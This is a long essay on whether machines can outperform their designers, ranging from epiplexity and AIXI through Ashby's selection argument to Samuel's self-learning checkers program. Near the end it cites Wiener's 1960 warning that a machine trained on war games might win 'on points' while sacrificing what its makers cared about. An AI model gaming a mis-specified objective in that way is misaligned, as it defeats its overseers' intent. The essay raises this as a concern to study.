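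Nobody knows the best first move in chess. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn, a game in which each side moves 40 times has 30^80 possible continuations, or roughly 10^118. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information don't count the work of examining them. In effect, both apply to an observer with unlimited computing power, who would know the perfect game as soon as somebody explained the rules. Anyone else can learn the rules and still not know the best moves.

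These measures also do not track ability. A record of a million coin tosses has about as high a K as a string of that length can have, but it is useless. Perfect chess has a low K. A program that reproduced every blunder in an amateur's career would have a higher K, because it would need a long list of exceptions, yet it would lose most of its games. So a machine can be far better at chess than its makers even if its K is no higher than the K of what they typed in. Premise 2 is roughly true of description length, but the design-limit argument needs it to be true of ability.

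### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon and New York University, proposed a measure for observers whose computing power is limited. They call it epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". Let X be some data and T a limit on running time. Consider every program P that runs within the limit and assigns a probability to each possible dataset, and let P* be the one that makes this sum smallest:

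|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

|P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it assigned to the data that actually turned up, and E means the average over the datasets that could turn up. The second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the help of the program's predictions, so it is small when the predictions are good. The two parts of the minimum get their own names:

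- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))]

Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random. For coin tosses, the best program is a short one that assigns every outcome the same probability, so epiplexity is low and entropy is high. For a string that alternates 0 and 1, both are low. Epiplexity is high only when a long program predicts so much better than a short one that the improvement justifies the extra length.

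By this measure, computing can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is still only 256 bits. But the entropy looks like nearly a million bits to an observer with limited time, provided such generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe. All the new information is noise, however, and the epiplexity hardly rises.

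Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computing can create structure too. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its old state and those of its two neighbours. Only 256 such rules exist. The researchers trained neural networks of the kind used in language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later.

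| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | Low |
| 54 | Its own state, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Running rule 15 for 48 steps just shifts the whole row 48 places, and the networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, but they improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network that doesn't have enough computing power to calculate every step can do better by learning how these patterns behave. The descriptions of rules 30 and 54 are equally short and nearly the same, but only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn.

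In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks wrote out intermediate rows before giving the final one. With little computing power, they did worse than networks that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount, they suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short solution of applying the rule repeatedly. Similarly, a chess player who could run minimax to the end of the game would not need to know openings or strategy.

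Another experiment bears directly on whether a learner can acquire only what its source contains. A program generated sequences of eight symbols by looking up probabilities in a table, without estimating anything. The network received the sequences and part of the table. To predict well, it had to use the entries it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its final accuracy matched that of a method that does both.

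Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play and reached superhuman strength with no human games. Its network has tens of millions of parameters, while the rules and training procedure are short. They conclude that the computation produced the information in the network. With unlimited computing power, the best strategy would contain very little information. They did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, so this is only an analogy with the automata, and a parameter count can greatly overstate how much a network has learned. But the analogy seems right, and it is hard to see where else AlphaZero's knowledge of chess could have come from.

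Epiplexity does not measure ability either, and Finzi and colleagues warn that structure learned from one kind of data may be useless for a given task. In one encouraging case, however, they trained some networks on chess games written with the moves first and the final position after them, and others on the same games with the position first. The networks that saw the position first had to infer how the game had reached it, and the estimated epiplexity was higher. After further training on new tasks, these networks solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

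### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, is the extreme case of a short description with enormous ability. At step k, it chooses its action aₖ by this formula:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The r's are the rewards from now until the last step, m. The final sum covers every program q that fits everything AIXI has observed so far and the future it is considering. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and shorter programs get more weight. Before the brackets, each "max" picks the best action and each Σ sums over the ways the environment might respond ("arg max" means the action that gives the maximum). This resembles minimax, except that AIXI averages over the possible responses, where a chess player assumes the worst.

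A person wrote the definition of AIXI, and it fits on one line, or a few with explanations. Anyone who thinks that people cannot specify something more intelligent than themselves has to explain what is wrong with this example. One possible answer is Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of reference machine, and that it performs terribly if the choice is perverse. That weakens the example, but it does little to support the idea that a definition cannot describe more intelligence than its author has.

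But AIXI does not show that people can build such a thing. No computer can run it, because it would have to determine whether each possible program will ever produce the right output, and no general procedure can do that. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps, and it needs roughly 2^l × t steps for each decision. Even if programs were limited to 300 bits, far too short to be useful, each decision would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers would need shortcuts that the definition does not provide.

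## Must designers understand what they build?

A machine's abilities can exceed what its makers programmed into it, but perhaps they must still understand those abilities before they can build them. If so, nobody could build a mind greater than their own, because they could not understand how it worked. People were arguing about this before electronic computers existed.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

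In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, with long notes of her own. In Note G (reprinted in full in the notebook *Ada Lovelace*, 2012), she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

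Someone can know how to order a computer to find the ten-thousandth prime number without knowing that the answer is 104,729. Lovelace's remark is true if it means that people must know how to specify a procedure, but that doesn't limit what the procedure can achieve. To support the design limit, the remark would have to mean that a machine can do only what we know how to do ourselves, which is not what she wrote.

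Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark described the machines she had evidence about and left open whether some machine could learn. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned.

He also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and expected the wrong thing. He thought the objection mistakenly assumes that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, an error to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone.

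A machine can surprise its designer without being smarter, though, as a faulty kettle might. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to predict its reply to a new number from its earlier replies. Nobody would call that program smarter than Turing. His examples show that programmers do not foresee everything their programs do, but not that a program can do anything better than its programmer.

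Later in the same paper, Turing suggested building something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He wrote that an ordinary programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, whereas the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. This describes neural network training well, since engineers usually cannot say why the finished network gives one answer and not another. Schoolteachers know just as little about what happens in their pupils' brains, yet some pupils surpass their teachers.

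### Programs that print programs

Building without understanding may be possible, but it is also worth asking what follows if the makers do understand their machine. Alexander's theorem about ideal reasoners is the most exact answer anyone has given. It ranks agents by the ordinals they can name, and the names are programs that print other programs:

- The program "End" stops at once and prints nothing. It names 0.
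- The program "Print('End')" prints the name of 0. It names 1.
- A program that prints that program names 2, and so on.
- A short loop can print all of these names, one after another, forever. It names ω, the first ordinal after all the whole numbers.
- A program that prints the loop names ω + 1.

In general, a program that prints only names of ordinals is itself a name for the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals it names. Going from 0, 1, 2, … to ω takes some insight, because one has to notice the pattern and write a loop instead of another "Print". Each later leap, such as the one from ω, ω·2, ω·3, … to ω², requires a new idea. Alexander conjectures that each leap takes more intelligence than the ones before it, which is why he uses ordinals to measure intelligence.

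In this theory, an agent is the set of statements it knows. All of these statements are true, and the set includes all their logical consequences. The intelligence level of an agent A, written ‖A‖, is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which A knows a name. If A knows names for all the whole numbers and for no other ordinals, then ‖A‖ is ω.

A "totally endorses" another agent, B, if two conditions hold:

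- A knows B's code. For any kind of statement, A knows a program that lists exactly the cases B knows.
- A knows that B is truthful, meaning that whatever B knows is true.

According to the theorem, if A totally endorses B, then ‖A‖ > ‖B‖. Because A knows B's code, A knows a program n that prints every ordinal name B knows. Because A also knows that B is truthful, A knows that n is itself an ordinal name. This n names ‖B‖, and A's level, ‖A‖, is greater than every ordinal A can name.

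For example, if B's level is ω, A can print all of B's names with one program. That program names ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1.

It follows that no agent can totally endorse itself, since its level would then have to be greater than itself. William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that a mechanical agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. There is also no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because a descending sequence of ordinals always ends. Alexander offers this as evidence against runaway self-improvement. He argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and has made sure that the new machine believes no mathematical falsehoods, so the new machine ranks lower.

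### Whether real makers meet the conditions

Under the theorem, a stranger who knew a machine's code and knew that it was truthful would outrank it just as surely as its maker would, so the theorem limits makers only if making a machine gives them both kinds of knowledge. To support the claim that it does, Alexander cites a remark from a 1951 lecture by the logician Kurt Gödel that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures, because they can have only those he gave them. This is false of ordinary making. Someone who writes down a random 300-digit number has fixed its prime factors but almost certainly doesn't know what they are.

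The theorem does not apply to the makers of a trained system, because they do not know that the system is truthful. They do have its code, including every weight, and if it goes on learning after release, Alexander points out, we can imagine telling them everything it has observed since. But a language model makes false statements, so nobody can know that all its statements are true. Even if some future model never made a mathematical mistake, its makers would need to prove that, and proving that a machine is truthful is much harder than aiming to build a truthful one.

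Makers can sometimes vouch for what their machine produces. Suppose a program announces a theorem only after a separate checker has verified every step of the proof. Makers who trust the axioms and the checker know that every announced theorem is true. They also have the code, so idealised versions of them, who know every consequence of the axioms, would rank above the program. Yet the program might still prove a theorem that no mathematician on the team had been able to prove. The idealised makers would already have known the result, but the real makers did not, and they would reasonably say that the program had outdone them.

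The theorem therefore ranks idealised provers and does not measure performance. A chess engine with no knowledge of ordinal names would have level 0 however well it played. Alexander notes that some very intelligent people do not know what ordinals are.

He also makes an exception for two designers who each write part of a machine and keep that part secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so the machine may outrank both. He compares this with the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. The exception is less helpful when the maker is a team, because the team as a whole has the complete code. If the members pooled their knowledge and could also prove the machine truthful, the theorem would apply to them again.

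### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith think makers need a mathematical model of the intelligence they want to build, as well as the code. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, so no program can reproduce it, and that general intelligence requires such dialogue. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they allowed that a computer can partially emulate a mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

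*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026), the newest version of their argument, relies on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, so players who start with $100 have about $13,000 on average after 100 rounds. That average is high only because a few players become enormously rich, and a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 is left with 52 cents.

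The connection with machine learning is as follows. Training looks for a program f that makes the average error on n examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far the program's answer is from it. But engineers want a small R(f), the expected error on new cases. Statistical theory links error on the examples to R(f) only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing in ways the past does not reveal, so this condition never holds and nobody can collect adequate examples of human intelligence.

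Landgrebe and Smith are right that a good record on past examples guarantees nothing if the world changes, but that doesn't prove a system will fail. People also learn from the past without any guarantee of how they will perform in the future. Non-ergodicity alone can't make a system impossible to model, since the gamble is non-ergodic and one sentence describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. That may be true, but then their conclusion depends on some further property of those systems.

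They also say that the human brain can respond suitably to new, non-ergodic situations without preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. They call themselves strict materialists. By their own account, then, the brain is a physical object that can cope with an unpredictable world, and evolution produced it without anyone having a mathematical model of minds.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that computers are different because they execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. This is true in a sense, but the model doesn't have to be a model of a mind. A chess engine is entirely mathematical, yet it doesn't model a grandmaster's brain. Engineers training a network need an exact description of the training procedure, but not of the abilities it produces. Similarly, bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Rapaport's distinction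 between doing a thing the brain's way and getting the same results applies here too.

Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive when they criticise some quick replies to their argument. One reply is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, so it can approximate intelligence. They point out that the theorem behind this reply guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It also covers only fixed functions on a bounded range of inputs.

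Another reply appeals to David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, and hence a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would have to start from the state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This seems a good objection to trying to build a mind this way. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict its surroundings. But a living person also goes through only one course of events and cannot predict the world, so the simulation would be no more limited than the person it copied.

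Much of the 2026 paper is about flaws in the tests that developers use to compare AI systems. It concedes that a flawed test does not show that an ability is absent, and that these flaws do not prove its thesis. The thesis is about general intelligence in an open-ended world, so even if it were true, a machine could still outperform humans at any task for which a partial model is good enough.

### Is human-level AI too hard to learn?

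Engineers who train a machine on examples do not need to understand minds, but the learning itself might take too long. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have proved that it would. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can also use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

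Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does slightly better than chance at behaving like a person:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

A situation s is described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in s. If people might do 2 of 8 possible things, a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and A has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

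Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². If the time doubles with every extra bit instead, 100 extra bits multiply it by about 10^30. They show intractability in the usual way, by connecting the problem to one that computer scientists already consider intractable:

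1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies examples and promises that either a short, fast program predicts them perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones.
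4. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, there is almost certainly none.
5. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2.

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" whose likeness to humans disappears under rigorous testing.

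*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in step 3. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on only one source of examples, human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs of natural scenes have regularities. A method might do well on human behaviour and fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

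Guerzhoy supports the point by arguing that the same proof would lead to absurd conclusions. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them, though machines have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

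A defender could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is varied enough to include patterns no machine can learn. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, and some of these, such as encryption with a secret key, produce results that nobody can predict without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps, because an AI system does not have to guess secret keys to be as intelligent as a person, and learning may become easier if the examples include the person's intermediate steps. He adds that every real learning method learns some patterns more easily than others, as networks designed for images do with images compared with arbitrary data. A proof that human-level learning is impossible would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a reason why no learning method could be well suited to it.

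His objection seems correct. He acknowledges that he has not proved the opposite, and human-level learning may still be too hard in practice. But even a sound version of the proof would give little support to the design-limit argument, because a machine can outdo people without resembling them. The proof counts a program's behaviour as a success only if a person might have behaved that way, so a chess move too good for any human to find would count as a failure.

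### Gödel's theorem limits machines, not designers

Discussions of the design limit often bring in an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931:

1. For any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, there is a true statement that it cannot prove.
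2. A human mathematician who understands the machine can see that the statement is true.
3. Therefore no such machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

If the argument works, it limits every machine, even one built by a maker far more intelligent than any human. The design-limit argument, by contrast, would allow such a maker to build a machine that surpasses us, as long as the machine did not surpass its maker.

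Most of the dispute is about the second step. To see that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the machine is consistent, and if the machine is complicated, there may be nobody who knows this. Makers who cannot prove that a trained system is truthful lack similar knowledge, although Alexander's proof does not use Gödel's technique.

Turing discussed an argument of this kind in 1950. He granted that for any machine there are questions it must get wrong or leave unanswered, but he noted that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He thought people give wrong answers often enough themselves that they should not be too pleased when a machine gives one. A person who finds a question that one machine cannot answer has also outdone only that machine, and another may be cleverer. A machine that cannot prove some statement could still beat everybody at chess.

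### What the makers of a better player lose

Designers cannot predict every move of a machine that outplays them. If a programmer could predict, without help and within the time limits of a game, her chess engine's move in any position, she could play those moves herself and would play exactly as well as the engine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of MIRI, named this unpredictability "Vingean uncertainty" after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing characters more intelligent than himself.

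The conditions about help and time matter because otherwise she could work out the engine's moves by hand or read them off a second copy.

She can still predict a lot. She can estimate from the ratings what share of the points the engine will take from an opponent, although she cannot say how it will win any particular game. She can predict the obvious moves, such as recapturing a queen, and if she wrote the rule for bishops correctly, she can be sure the engine will not move one like a knight. After the game, she can often work out why a move was good. But she cannot approve every move in advance, the way a bridge designer can check the load on every beam before construction starts.

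A designer's inability to predict her engine's moves does not prove that it plays well. A program that picks its moves at random is just as hard to predict, and it loses nearly every game. She has to play against her engine to find out whether it is better than she is.

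## Ashby's question: can a chess machine outplay its designer?

Games can tell a programmer whether her engine plays better than she does. They can also make the engine better, and the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an argument on this in 1952. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He presented his argument in March at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics in New York, and published an article in May under the title *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*

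Ashby chose the word "outplay" to exclude wins by sheer calculation. Claude Shannon had already remarked in *Scientific American* in February 1950, in a passage now reprinted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, but a machine can do that by calculation alone. In Ashby's version, if the designer can see only three moves ahead, the machine is limited to three as well. Both then have to judge who stands better in the positions they can see, and the machine outplays its designer only if it judges better. Since the designer wrote the machine's program, it is hard to see where better judgement could come from.

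Ashby's answer was a mechanism with three steps:

1. A source of random noise produces candidate rules for judging positions. One might value knights near the centre, another might value pawns on black squares, and most are useless.
2. The machine plays games with these rules.
3. It keeps the rules that win and discards the ones that lose.

The designer does not have to know which rules are good. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a 1981 collection of Ashby's papers, Ashby asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. He concluded that it can if it uses information from its own experience. On this view, the machine's true designer is the person together with the environment, much as Descartes's "total cause" of a machine includes its data and opponents.

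### Noise, enumeration and selection

Two engineers at the Macy conference, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that noise adds no information and that a machine could do as well by going through the possible rules systematically.

Both points are correct. Noise has no connection with chess, so nobody could learn from it which rules are good. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate rules is better than the designer's. A machine that tests them in random order will need about half a million tests on average, and so will a machine that works through the list in order, if the good rule is equally likely to be anywhere on it.

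But neither point affects Ashby's conclusion, because the information comes from the games, and their results can favour a rule that the designer would have rejected. Ashby had built a machine that worked from a fixed list, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, and the boxes disturbed one another. Whenever the needles were not all stable at the centre, the machine changed its own settings until they were. The settings came from a table of random numbers, which gave about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby did not foresee which of them would work.

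The designer still has to supply a set of candidate rules that includes one better than his own, and a suitable opponent. A machine that plays only against its designer may keep a rule that exploits one of his bad habits, and so beat him without judging positions any better in general.

### An amplifier for intelligence

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, extended the argument from chess to any problem too hard for people. He pointed out that the Romans could not have solved their engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower available, although his muscles supply about a tenth of one. Ashby calculated that amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give the user an IQ of a million.

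Ashby then considered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than its designer can. He replied that medieval engineers must often have said that no machine could put out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker can drive a whole factory by shovelling coal into a furnace, because the power comes from the burning coal rather than his muscles. Similarly, a gardener only has to pick out a sieve, and the sieve then picks out the stones.

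Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in this way because he saw finding an answer as selecting it from candidates, which are easy to produce. He calculated that a simple equation of 13 symbols, in a suitable code, takes 73 yes-or-no signals, and that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, by bouncing left or right, produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may write the same equation too, but she becomes a mathematician when she stops writing false ones.

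Selection can be measured in bits. Picking one candidate out of N takes log₂ N bits, so twenty yes-or-no choices can pick one out of 2^20, or about a million. In Ashby's example, a man chooses between two plumbers, which is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the man had already ruled out nearly everybody else in the directory by knowing that they were not plumbers, or by not knowing them at all. The secretary gets her 15.6 bits from the people who compiled the directory. Ashby's other example is better. Suppose we want a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. We can write down these conditions in a minute, but a machine that found a form of organisation to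 meet them would have selected it from an enormous number of possibilities.

In chess, the machine has to get these bits from its games. A game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit, and supplies a full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If the machine wins 90% of its games, a game supplies about 0.47 bits on average. Selecting one rule from a million therefore takes at least 20 games. In practice it could take vastly more, because 20 games are enough only if each one eliminates half of the remaining rules, and a game often provides information about only the rule the machine used.

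Ashby spent the second half of his paper on this difference between the best case and the worst. To show how bad the worst case can be, he imagined a chess position with ten men on each side, each able to move to about six squares. He calculated that a machine examining a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both sides. This seems to be a slip, because he multiplied as if all ten men moved at once, giving 6^10 possibilities per turn. A chess player moves one man at a time and has about 60 choices, so four turns give 60^4, or about 13 million possibilities, which the machine could examine in about 13 seconds.

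But his general point is right, and the clicking lock illustrates it too. A problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100^1000 combinations, but a machine that can settle each part separately needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would often divide up like this. He thought chess was an unusually awkward case, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position, and he warned that it might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

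### When a good result is easy to recognise

Ashby's method requires that the machine can recognise a good result more easily than it can produce one, which is often possible. Anybody who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but few people can force it against a master. It takes a minute to check a completed sudoku and perhaps an hour to complete one. Computer scientists generally believe, although nobody has proved it, that solutions to many problems take enormously longer to find than to check.

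Checking a result is sometimes hard too. Checkmate shows who won but not which of the winner's forty moves were good, and confirming that a move was the best available may take as much calculation as finding it. Small improvements are also hard to detect. A rule for choosing moves that makes a player 20 rating points stronger raises its expected share of the points from 50% to about 53%. Without draws, it takes roughly 1,200 games for that advantage to be twice the typical effect of luck.

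Outside games, a test may take too long or cost too much. Nobody can try out a million forms of society for ten years each. Ashby proposed searching in a model instead. Leverrier and Adams did this when they found Neptune by calculation in a few months, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. But this works only if the model is accurate, and nobody has a model of society as good as Newton's model of the planets. Some achievements may have no test at all, since someone who cannot write a great novel may also fail to recognise one.

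### Samuel's checkers program

The first well-known program to put something like Ashby's idea into practice played checkers, or draughts. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and further when captures were possible. It used minimax to carry the scores of the final positions back to the current one, and usually took about 30 seconds to move.

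The score of a position was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆.

Each t is a feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each c is its weight. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify their weights, or even whether a feature was good or bad.

To learn the weights, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after its moves:

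1. Alpha recorded the score of its position.
2. At its next turn, it looked ahead from the new position and calculated a new score.
3. It subtracted the old score from the new one. Samuel called the difference delta.
4. If delta was positive, the old score had probably been too low, so features that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight and features that had counted against it deserved less. If delta was negative, the reverse was true.

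This works because a score based on looking ahead is usually more reliable than one based only on the current position. The program could use the better estimate to correct the worse one, without a human teacher.

Samuel smoothed out the corrections so that a single odd move would not upset everything. For each feature the program kept a correlation C, which it updated by the rule

new C = old C + (s − old C)/N,

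where s is +1 if the feature and delta had the same sign and −1 if they did not, and N was between 16 and 256. Features with higher correlations got larger weights. The feature with the lowest correlation got a black mark after each move, and after eight black marks the program replaced it with the next one on the reserve list.

If Alpha won a game, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track. This is close to Ashby's scheme of keeping what wins and discarding what loses. But the new features came from a list rather than from noise, which supports Bigelow and Wiesner's view that randomness is unnecessary.

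Samuel set the piece-advantage term himself and did not let the program change it. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to get better at "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces. If he had left it out, the program could have made its scores perfectly consistent by choosing features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board.

Samuel's program played extremely poorly at the start of a first series of 28 games. After about 20 games, fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. Samuel claimed that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. But his detailed results are from games between Alpha and Beta, so they give little direct evidence about how the program did against him.

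It is also unclear whether the program met Ashby's condition. It could examine many more positions than Samuel could, so a win against him might have been due to calculation. But the learning changed the weights and not the basic depth of the search, so the improvement over those 28 games was in judgement. Samuel had also tried a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored some 53,000 positions with their scores. When one of them came up during a later search, its score already reflected several moves of look-ahead, so the program in effect searched further ahead, and Ashby would have had to discount that gain.

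It is harder to say how much of the judgement was Samuel's own. He admitted that no one had found a satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features. Some of the features on his list were related to ideas that experts use, and he had discovered others more or less by accident. He could not define some of the experts' ideas well enough to program them. The program could find better weights than he knew, but only for features he had thought of.

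### The Nealey games

The program became famous in 1962, when it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter called him a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master. He did not win the state title until 1966.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the much stronger checkers program Chinook, analyzed the game in a 1997 book, in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. According to Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he gave up the last piece guarding his back row and let Samuel's program have a king for nothing. Nine moves later Samuel's program blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He said afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending.

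They played six more games by post the following year. Nealey won one and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games each against the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvements but conceded that the program still could not outplay masters. Popular writers still claimed for years that computers were unbeatable at checkers, and in 1992 a Canadian funding official asked Schaeffer whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years earlier.

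These defeats show that the legend was false, but they are not evidence for the design limit, because a program can be much weaker than Hellman and still be stronger than its author.

### Wiener and Samuel disagree about the program

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, took Samuel's program as proof that machines can outdo their makers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in May 1960, he rejected the common belief that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. Checkers machines could defeat their programmers after some hours of learning, and people who had played them said their tactics were original.

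Wiener was mainly worried about control. He allowed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but they might do so only long after it had acted. He also saw that a machine might pass its test for success without achieving what its makers wanted. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might win "on points" while sacrificing everything its makers cared about, including the survival of their country. Recognising a good result can therefore also fail when the machine applies its makers' test exactly, because they specified the wrong test.

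Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In extracts collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argues, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

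This is odd coming from Samuel, who had claimed that his own program could learn to outplay its author. His point about intentions is reasonable, since the program played to win because he had fixed the sign of the piece advantage. But he had not put in the weights it ended up with, and his 1959 paper had described their correct values as "unknown and unspecified". He could reply that he had put in the procedure that produced them. That is true in the same sense as Lovelace's remark, and like her remark it does little to limit what the program can do.

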